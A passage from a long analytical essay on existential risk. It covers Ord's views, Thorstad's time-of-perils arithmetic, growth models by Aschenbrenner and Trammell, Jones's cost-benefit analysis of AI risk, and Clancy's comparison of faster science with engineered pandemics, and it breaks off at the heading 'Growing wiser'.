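The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks how much people should give up to protect humanity's future. On Ord's way of valuing the future, a safer humanity has a longer future to protect, so the case for making it even safer keeps getting stronger. The reviewer thinks this reasoning has no natural stopping point short of bankruptcy, and proposes that each generation protect the future only far enough ahead for its own projects to have a point. Ord's own recommendation is modest. He would like the world to spend at least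 as much on preventing its own destruction as it spends on ice cream, which would be more than a hundred times what it spends now. That removes the worry about present policy, but the theoretical objection still applies to a society that has already taken the cheap precautions.

Ord thinks most of the hard questions about value can wait for the Long Reflection, which would draw on moral philosophy to compare possible futures, and on science, economics and political theory to find out which are achievable. The Notre Dame reviewer replies that some can't wait, because the answers affect which catastrophes people should try hardest to prevent. For example, on one ethical view, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Someone who held this view might think a peaceful extinction better than a long future, and would care far more about preventing a permanent dystopia.

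The reviewer finds two answers to this in Ord's book. One is that surviving humans might one day relieve the suffering of alien life. The other, more important, is that nobody can be sure the view is correct, and humanity can still choose extinction later if it survives but can't undo extinction. The second answer is good but incomplete because, as the reviewer points out, survival can also close off options, since people might become trapped in a terrible future they can't end. Keeping options open favours survival only if that is sufficiently unlikely.

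### Humanity as a single agent

Ord often writes about humanity as if it were a reckless young person who needs to learn patience and prudence. He says that whether humanity survives "is thus a choice humanity will make". The Notre Dame reviewer notes that one of Ord's moral arguments treats the species as a kind of group agent with virtues of its own. The reviewer objects that if adding future generations were bad on balance, a prudent humanity might choose to die out peacefully. Ord again answers by appealing to moral uncertainty.

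The comparison also has a practical weakness, because no single agent makes humanity's choices. If twenty countries and companies each had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a given century, each might reasonably consider itself careful, but together they would produce a risk of about 18%, slightly more than Ord's one in six. That total could rise even as each of them became wiser, if enough others acquired the same technology.

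Ord knows that people do not act as one. He says that dealing with existential risk will take more coordination than humanity has ever managed, and he lists racing between companies among the reasons for concern about AI. He had expected a clear and present danger to unite people, but he concluded from Covid that the unity lasts a few months before the old political divisions return.

Ord's most direct answer is that people can change what they want. In the 2026 interview he pointed out that intellectuals a century ago widely expected societies to breed genetically superior humans once they had the means. Scientists later gained much of that ability, but almost nobody uses it, mainly because people came to think it was wrong. He hopes that researchers might come to see the most reckless AI work the same way. Such a shared norm could reduce risk without a world government or a single decision-maker.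 But it would have to withstand much stronger temptations, because a company that gives up the most powerful AI may expect to lose its whole business to a rival, while companies lost very little by giving up human cloning.

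## Why the length of the period decides what reducing risk is worth

In 1984 Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Some philosophers have concluded that even a slight reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal. One form of this view is that the best ways available today to reduce existential risk have enormous expected value because of the size of the future. Thorstad calls this the astronomical value thesis.

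In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk tends to undermine the thesis, even though it might seem to support it, since people usually have more reason to guard against likely disasters than unlikely ones. A civilisation that faces a one-in-five risk every century probably has a short future, so saving it this century doesn't save very much. The exception is a civilisation whose danger will soon end, and the arithmetic shows how soon that has to be.

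### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's example of a pessimistic estimate, the future is worth 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which is *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards. Multiplying *fr* by *v*/*r* gives *fv*, so the level of risk cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk makes the cut more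 likely to save humanity but makes the expected future proportionally shorter.

Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one extra century. That is still a lot, since 8 billion people live 800 billion years between them in a century. But a single project may reduce the risk by only a tiny amount. Thorstad imagines an action that cuts it by one trillionth, which on these figures is worth about ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

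The problem gets worse if we compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. A pessimist could argue that this comparison is fairer, because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. But a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%, and only 0.005*v* if it is 20%.

### Growing value and lasting cuts

Future centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may contain more people with better lives. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk under several kinds of growth, assuming a risk of 20% per century. If the value of a century rises in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth 10*v*, the cut is worth 0.5*v*. If value rises with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. If it rises with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut is worth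 about 60*v*.

At a risk of 0.2%, the same three kinds of growth make the cut worth 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and about 75 million *v*. Growth raises the value of the cut much more on the optimist's assumptions because most of that value lies in distant centuries, which a civilisation in constant danger will probably never reach.

If the value of each century grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, this happens when each century is worth at least 25% more than the last. Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible, and points out that if incomes kept growing by 2.1% a year, the average person would earn more than 10^100 dollars a year within 110 centuries.

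But growth could matter even if it eventually stopped. If the value of a century jumped to a thousand times its present level after this century and stayed there, the 10% cut would be worth about 80*v*, even with a permanent risk of 20%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a spacefaring civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might still create enormous value every year. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on the next few centuries not being vastly more valuable than this one.

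Making a reduction in risk last longer helps less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds ten centuries of value, or 10*v*. Permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 18% per century adds only 0.56*v*. Permanently cutting it to 2% adds 45*v*, because even a 2% risk would probably end civilisation within a few thousand years. A permanent cut of 99.9% would add almost 5,000*v*, but that would be close to what Ord calls existential security, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could eliminate the risk for all time.

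### If the danger ends after *N* centuries

Suppose the time of perils hypothesis is true, and the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries. Let *S* be the value of a future in which the risk has already fallen to its post-peril level. If that level is 0.1% per century, *S* is 999*v*. Four steps then give the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*.

1. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*.
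2. A civilisation that survives this century can expect *v*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*]/*r* from the perilous period, including this century.
3. It also has a chance of (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and reaching a future worth *S*.
4. Multiplying the gain in survival by these two benefits gives the value of the cut:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)*S*

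The part before the plus sign is always less than *fv*, so any astronomical value has to come from the part that contains *S*. If the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century, that part shrinks by a fifth with each extra perilous century and halves about every three centuries. Thorstad's table gives the value of a 10% cut in risk in this case.

| Post-peril risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
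|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The cut in risk is worth a lot only if the perilous period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. With a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the value of the cut falls from 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries to 2.8*v* if it lasts ten. If it lasts fifty, the cut is worth 0.1*v*, as in the simple model, and how safe the world eventually becomes makes almost no difference.

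The table also shows that Thorstad's slogan needs a qualification, because pessimism about the present can raise the value of a cut when the perilous period is short. With a post-peril risk of 0.1% and a perilous period of two centuries, a 10% cut is worth 16*v* if the current risk is 20% but only 2*v* if it is 2%. Pessimism lowers the value when the period is long. With a period of fifty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.1*v* at a risk of 20% and 0.8*v* at 2%.

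Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has a 64% chance of living to Monday and should spend heavily on improving that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time they have.

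The example is persuasive partly because a year is so long. Fifty perilous centuries correspond to about seven weeks, after which the chance of survival is about 1 in 70,000. Ten centuries correspond to ten days, and someone with an 11% chance of surviving ten days would still have good reason to try to improve those odds. The value of reducing risk falls steeply as the period gets longer, but the effort doesn't suddenly become hopeless at any particular length.

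The formula also implies that shortening the perilous period by a century raises the chance of reaching safety exactly as much as removing all of this century's risk. If the risk is 20% per century, a limit on technology that cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would improve the chance of reaching safety only if it delayed safety by less than about 11 years, unless it also made later centuries safer.

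### Not knowing how long the danger will last

Thorstad's two people know how long they will be in danger, but humanity doesn't. This uncertainty strengthens the case for reducing risk. Someone who might be facing either the dangerous weekend or the dangerous year should plan mainly for the weekend, because their efforts would almost certainly fail if the danger lasted a year.

Suppose the perilous period is equally likely to last two centuries or fifty, and the post-peril risk is 0.1%. The 10% cut is worth 16*v* in the short case and 0.1*v* in the long case, so its expected value is about 8*v*. Putting the average length of 26 centuries into the formula instead gives about 0.2*v*, roughly a fortieth of the correct figure. Almost all the value comes from the short possibilities, so even a fairly low probability of a short period can make the cut valuable. A 1% probability of two perilous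 centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% contributes 1.6*v* on its own, sixteen times what the whole cut is worth in the simple model.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay that criticises Thorstad, applies similar reasoning to the level of risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the estimate was at least ten times too high. If the Stern figure and one ten times lower seem equally plausible, the estimated chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the chance that the lower figure is right.

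That is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it doesn't make reducing risk worth more in the simple model. If risk and value are both constant, cutting risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* at every level of risk, so it is also worth *fv* to someone who is unsure of the level. For the cut to be worth more, there must be some chance that a high risk will fall. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, possibly a benign superintelligence that neutralises the other dangers. With a 5% chance of safety after two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, that possibility contributes 8*v*. If safety takes twenty centuries to arrive, the contribution is only 0.15*v*.

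### How small a probability is enough

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so critics have to show that a very long future is vanishingly unlikely. He draws on earlier work by Ord and others, who warned that when a model gives a tiny probability of something important, the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than that probability.

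Bentham's Bulldog makes the same argument with bigger numbers. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, he supposes a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would survive other dangers long enough to reach it. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than if safety were certain to follow. That reduction hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people, one of Bostrom's estimates. But if the risk is 20% per century, a 10% chance of surviving until safety implies a perilous period of about eleven centuries. If the period lasted fifty centuries, the chance would be about 1 in 56,000.

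Thorstad gave a full answer in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He calls this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit", because its users assign a substantial probability to a surprising claim without giving much new evidence for it. He says that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and that the sensible response is to ask how plausible each one is.

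According to Thorstad, the strong version of the time of perils hypothesis requires risk to be 10–20% this century, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years. He thinks it is far from obvious that the probability of all this is near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. In *High risk, low reward*, he had already examined the usual arguments for the hypothesis, from growing wisdom, growing wealth and space settlement, and found them inconclusive. He had set advanced AI aside as too large a subject.

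His other objection is that repeated use of the gambit makes reducing risk far less valuable. The strongest case for longtermism, the view that the best thing people can do today is usually to benefit the far future, also depends on claims about how many people there will be, how good their lives will be and which moral theory is correct. Assigning a 1% probability to one doubtful claim makes reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. Doing so for twelve independent claims makes it 10^24 times less valuable. Thorstad calls this line of objection "shedding zeroes" and is developing it in a book manuscript titled *Beyond longtermism*.

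Some thinkers also doubt that people should act on very small probabilities at all. The mathematician Condorcet proposed ignoring probabilities of around one in 100,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton more recently suggested a threshold of one in two quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities aren't necessarily so small. They suggest that carefully spending a billion dollars would give society at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Thorstad thinks that estimates like this account only for ordinary uncertainty about whether a project works. Once people also include their doubts about the time of perils and about ethics, the chance of one of the best outcomes could fall below even Monton's threshold.

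Chappell's reply, printed with the Reflective Altruism post, is that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and puts the burden of proof on everyone else. Chappell finds it much stranger to be almost certain that humanity *won't* become safe. Both have a point, since anyone who puts the chance that humanity will become safe at 1%, or at one in a billion, owes an explanation.

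In the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, the cut is worth 160*v*. A 1 in 1,600 chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true in this form would add 0.1*v*, doubling the value of the cut in the simple model. If the post-peril risk were one in ten million per century, a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million would be enough to double it. With Bostrom's vast populations, the chance needed would be far lower. But a safer, longer and more populous future is also a stronger claim, so its probability should be lower too. Neither side has shown whether the greater value of such a future outweighs its lower probability.

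One commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* argues that expecting a truly enormous future requires overconfidence about the risk in later centuries. They say that the risk in the *N*th century shouldn't be much higher than 1/*N*, because surviving that long is evidence of a lower risk. This suggests a middle course in which the risk starts at 1 in 5 and then falls to 1 in 6, 1 in 7 and so on. Humanity could then expect about 58 centuries of survival over the next billion years, compared with four at a constant 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 1.5*v*, fifteen times its value in the simple model. That is still well short of the astronomical value it could have if the risk dropped sharply.

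### More detailed models

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the model so that risk can change from year to year. He combines four paths that risk could take with five ways that value could grow, and varies how long a reduction in risk lasts. The table takes some of his results for lowering risk by 0.01% of its original level for five years, and converts them into time lived by the world's present population.

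| Course of risk | Constant value | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| Gradual decline | 4.6 hours | 7 months |
| One perilous period | 3.2 days | 54,600 years |
| Two perilous periods | 2.7 days | 44,100 years |

The time of perils hypothesis makes the reduction about 18 times as valuable if value is constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows with the cube of time. The hypothesis and rapid growth each have a much larger effect when combined with the other. The gradual decline in risk adds surprisingly little, although a faster decline than the one Muñoz Morán chose would add more.

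A second perilous period lowers the value by only about 18%. However, these figures compare only one period with two, and the losses would grow if such periods kept returning.

Muñoz Morán also finds that making a reduction in risk last longer helps less and less. With one perilous period and constant value, extending the reduction from 5 years to 50 raises its value from 3.2 days to 32 days, but extending it to 500 years only raises it to 76 days, because little risk remains once the danger has passed. He doubts that the effects of most projects would last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later.

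Rethink Priorities' summary of these results concludes that, because the value is finite in all 20 combinations, a minuscule probability of one of them won't overshadow the rest. That doesn't follow, because finite values can differ enormously. A one-in-a-million chance of a single perilous period with cubic growth would contribute about 20 days of the world's life, over a hundred times as much as constant risk and constant value would if they were certain. Anyone who maximises expected value would therefore still base their decision on the unlikely scenario.

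*Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, acknowledges this problem. It says that even a 10% chance of the AI version of the time of perils could make reducing risk far more valuable than other causes, but that people who rely on this version alone must be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%. It also lists other possible futures, including some in which survival would be worth little or nothing, for instance because animal suffering outweighs everything good. In Thorstad's formula, *S* could then be negative, and a short perilous period would make matters worse.

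### What reducing risk is worth to people alive now

Existential risk can be important even if the astronomical value thesis is false. Thorstad's lowest figure for a 10% cut in this century's risk, 0.1*v*, equals ten years of life for everyone on Earth. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving 160 million lives, without counting anyone born later.

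Thorstad accepts in *High risk, low reward* that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's figure suggests how. If a billion dollars buys a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Governments of rich countries routinely spend far more to prevent a death. The estimate is very uncertain, and the best health programmes in poor countries may save lives for less. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the spending is worthwhile however long the perilous period lasts.

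Without the hypothesis, people have less reason to make sacrifices for the far future. A high and lasting risk works like a discount rate, since a benefit that arrives in ten centuries is worth little if humanity has only an 11% chance of being there to enjoy it. Thorstad points out that people can therefore give less weight to the distant future without believing that later lives matter less. Saving money for later generations also becomes less attractive, because they may never exist. More of the money should go to people alive today, and protecting them from extinction has to compete with protecting them from poverty and disease.

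## How wealth, safety spending and the pace of technology change the danger

Ord hopes that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but some economists think the danger could fall even if nobody becomes wiser or cares more about future generations. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. If technology made the world dangerous before people were rich enough to pay for protection, further economic growth might end the time of perils.

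### Paying for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model of this idea while at Columbia University. People in the model produce either consumption goods or safety goods, such as laboratory protection and better locks on nuclear weapons. The existential risk per year, *δ*, depends on the total amount of each:

*δ* = *k* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

*C* is consumption, *H* is safety output and *k* is a constant. The exponents *ε* and *β* measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety output lowers it. Aschenbrenner's simulation sets *ε* to 0.4 and *β* to 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety output would raise the risk by about 7%. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubled, people would have to produce about two and a half times as much safety.

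Whether the risk heads to zero depends mainly on the gap between the two exponents.

- If *ε* is smaller than *β*, growth makes the world safer even if the share of effort devoted to safety never changes.
- If *ε* is somewhat larger than *β*, the risk explodes if that share stays fixed. It can still fall to zero if people keep moving work and research into safety quickly enough.
- If *ε* is much larger than *β*, catastrophe is certain whatever people do. On the estimates Aschenbrenner uses for how quickly research gets harder, this happens once *ε* is somewhere between 1.5 and 3 times *β*.

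In the middle case, people move into safety quickly enough only if the value of extra consumption falls fast. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The risk falls to zero if *γ* is above 1, and most studies of people's behavior suggest that it is.

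In the middle case, risk rises for a while and then falls. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution as countries get richer. He thinks this case is the most likely, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though people now spend a larger share of their income on safety. But he found no good data on safety spending, and he calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". In the revised version, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), risk also rises and then falls.

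Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk of human-made catastrophe falls fast enough. If *X* is the sum of the risks in all future years, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*), which is above zero only if *X* is finite. If the risk falls slowly, from 1 in 5 this century to 1 in 6, 1 in 7 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 4/(*n* + 4), which shrinks towards zero because the risks add up without limit. If the risks are instead 1 in 25, 1 in 36, 1 in 49 and so on, humanity has an 80% chance of never destroying itself.

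### Stagnation and acceleration

Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The paper starts with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each level times the years humanity spends there, added up over all the levels. Faster growth shortens the time spent at every level, so it reduces the total risk if that total is finite. If the total is infinite, humanity is doomed at the present pace, so growing faster can't make its long-run chances worse.

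In this model, a civilisation that stops developing technology eventually meets catastrophe, because the risk continues every year. If it froze its technology at a risk of 0.1% per year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years. Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

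They then let people give up some consumption to reduce the risk. In their main example, people give up nothing at first and the risk rises. Once people are rich enough, they give up more and more, and the risk falls towards zero. In this example, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Growth can slow over time, but with the example's values, technology must still grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to be possible.

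Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation also starts from a risk of about 0.1% per year, but it gives humanity only a 19.3% chance of survival. Doubling population growth from 1% to 2% for thirty years, which speeds up the economy, raises the chance to 20.8%. The two simulations differ so much largely because the danger lasts much longer in the earlier one, where the risk keeps rising for centuries. In the later one, the risk starts to fall after about 25 years, a date Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make their graph clear. So neither simulation is evidence about how long the perilous period will be.

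The prediction is also very hard to test. In the 2019 simulation, faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first, and people living hundreds of years later would still wrongly conclude that it had been a mistake. A temporary boom really would be a mistake, because it would add danger without leaving the economy permanently larger. It would lower the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points.

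The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* draws a more careful conclusion, that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This means stagnation is usually not the safest choice, but it doesn't settle whether the world is now growing too slowly or too fast.

### What the models assume about safety

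Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his paper. But he objects that the original model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology. People might keep inventing dangerous technology even after they lost interest in consuming more.

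Trammell and Aschenbrenner designed the 2024 model partly to meet this objection. In that model, technology itself raises the risk, but people still reduce it as they get richer. This is a good reply, but it relies on another assumption, that the risk would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all the gains from new technology into safety. That seems reasonable for reactors and laboratories. It is less obvious for engineered pathogens, because even a society willing to pay almost anything for protection needs a defence that works against every small group able to make them.

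The 2019 equation also treats safety work as harmless. Sagan's worry about asteroid deflection shows why it may not be, and research on how to stop a virus can teach people how to make a worse one. In the 2024 model, safety includes bans on risky methods of production as well as spending on measures such as pandemic detection. A ban creates no new weapon, so the objection is weaker for that model. But when safety depends more on new inventions, it matters more which ones people choose.

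The most serious problem is that safety is a global public good. A country with 5% of the world's people gets roughly 5% of the benefit of preventing extinction. If it considered only its own citizens, it would reject any project that returned less than $20 to the world for every dollar spent. Aschenbrenner accepts that countries will probably spend too little. He replies that the process takes centuries, that institutions will probably aim for the best level of spending even if they miss it, and that nobody can predict what those institutions will look like.

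Rivalry between countries makes this hope harder to sustain. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the model, points out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Wealth also lets rivals buy more weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology can reduce total risk only if bad policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve at their own pace and divide the danger by the square of time. If the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is close to Ord's description of power growing quickly while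 wisdom doesn't keep up. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how far wealth improves policy, which is an assumption in the models rather than a result.

### How much risk to accept for AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to a single technology. He supposes that advanced AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption. In this model, the best policy is to use the AI until growth has raised that figure to ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

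| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk were 2% a year, people should not use the AI at all, whichever value of *γ* is right. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. The table is mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on *γ*, which also determines whether wealth makes people choose safety in Aschenbrenner's model.

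In a second model, the danger comes all at once, when people first switch the AI on. They should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if *γ* is 2, or 1.9% if it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives make far more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limits would be 29% and 26.5%.

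These high limits depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, as Parfit did. Giving later generations more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk, which rises above 90% in Jones's model if AI halves the death rate. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster forever when people live longer. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

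People can also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual American income. In his main example, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove half of that risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year to reduce it would be worthwhile, counting only the people alive today.

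That figure depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Neither argument shows that governments will spend more. Jones thinks AI companies impose huge costs on other people and that the market will almost certainly get the balance wrong without intervention.

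### Waiting and preparing

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no existential risk, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model assumes that halting technological progress is fatal. They describe different kinds of danger. A *state risk* builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, like the risk of nuclear war while countries have large arsenals. A *transition risk* comes from making a particular change, no matter how long people wait to make it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give the example of building an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown.

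State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, so it is a reason to hurry, but transition risk comes from the change itself and is a reason to prepare first. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a background risk of 0.2% a year, which would end if people developed advanced AI safely. Suppose also that developing it today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that each decade of preparation halves that risk.

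| Wait | Background risk during the wait | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 20 years | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 30 years | 5.8% | 1.25% | 7.0% |

The best delay is about 18 years. It would be about 51 years if the background risk were 0.02% a year, but at 1% a year any delay would make things worse. Delay would also make things worse if people didn't use the time to prepare, so the speed of preparation matters as much as either risk.

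Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration has no clear effect on transition risk. If each invention has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, inventing everything sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping permanently avoids the risk from inventions not yet made. Speed can help if one safety measure covers many experiments, as when health officials test sewage for new viruses, but it helps less if every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The case for acceleration is therefore much stronger for existing dangers than for those that people have yet to create.

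### Faster science and engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the benefits of faster science with the danger from engineered pandemics. He uses "time of perils" for a period that begins when small groups can make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year, which would delay that period by a year.

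He explains the basic trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild.

1. A year of science eventually raises incomes by about 0.25%, which makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better.
2. It also makes the grandchild's life longer, which adds another 0.26%.
3. But it exposes the child to one more year of danger, with an extra chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2*d*.
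4. The benefits and the cost are equal when *d* is about 0.2%.

Clancy's full model covers the whole population and gives less weight to later years, since past trends may stop being a good guide. In his preferred version, science is worth continuing as long as the danger kills less than 0.12% of people a year on average. He estimates the real figure from a forecasting tournament of specialists and superforecasters (people with good records on short-term questions). The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.002% a year and the specialists' about 0.04%. Both are well below the limit, so on either estimate faster science is worth having if the worst case is a pandemic that civilisation survives.

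Once extinction is considered, the case for faster science depends on whose risk estimate is used. The specialists' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. With the specialists' estimate, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present human welfare. That threshold is low, since in Thorstad's simple model the future is worth four hundred years even with a permanent risk of 20% per century. With the superforecasters' estimate, slower science is better only if the future is enormously valuable. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

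The main model also has no date at which the danger ends, so delaying its start by a year always avoids a year of danger. If faster science brought forward the end of the danger as well as its start, delay would avoid much less of it. Clancy accepts that it might then be better to speed up and spend less time in danger. But he also considers that AI might develop separately and produce defences against engineered viruses, in which case slowing the rest of science could keep the weapons from arriving before the defences.

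### Changing the order of arrival

This last possibility is an example of *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002, and Aschenbrenner presents his risk equation as a formal version of it. With the exponents in his simulation, producing 10% more of both consumption and safety raises the risk by about 1%, while producing 10% more safety alone lowers it by about 3%.

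Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their case for acceleration applies only when every technology speeds up together. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that helpful and dangerous methods are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years, and that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would disappear within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

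Without such a transformation, even five years could matter. Suppose a tool for making deadly viruses will arrive ten years before a reliable defence, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% in each year between them. The total risk is then 9.6%. Bringing both inventions forward by five years leaves that risk unchanged, but bringing only the defence forward cuts it to 4.9%. Delaying the tool by five years would do the same, provided the delay didn't also hold back the defence.

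## Wisdom, settlement of space and advanced AI as ways out of the danger

Getting inventions in the right order could help humanity survive the perilous period, but something still has to end it. Apart from growing wealth, the three main proposals are that humanity becomes wiser, settles other worlds, or builds AI that can protect it. Each would have to cut existential risk about 1,700-fold to bring it from Ord's estimate of one in six per century to one in 10,000. In Thorstad's model, the risk would also have to fall within a few centuries for a cut in today's risk to be enormously valuable.

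### Growing wiser

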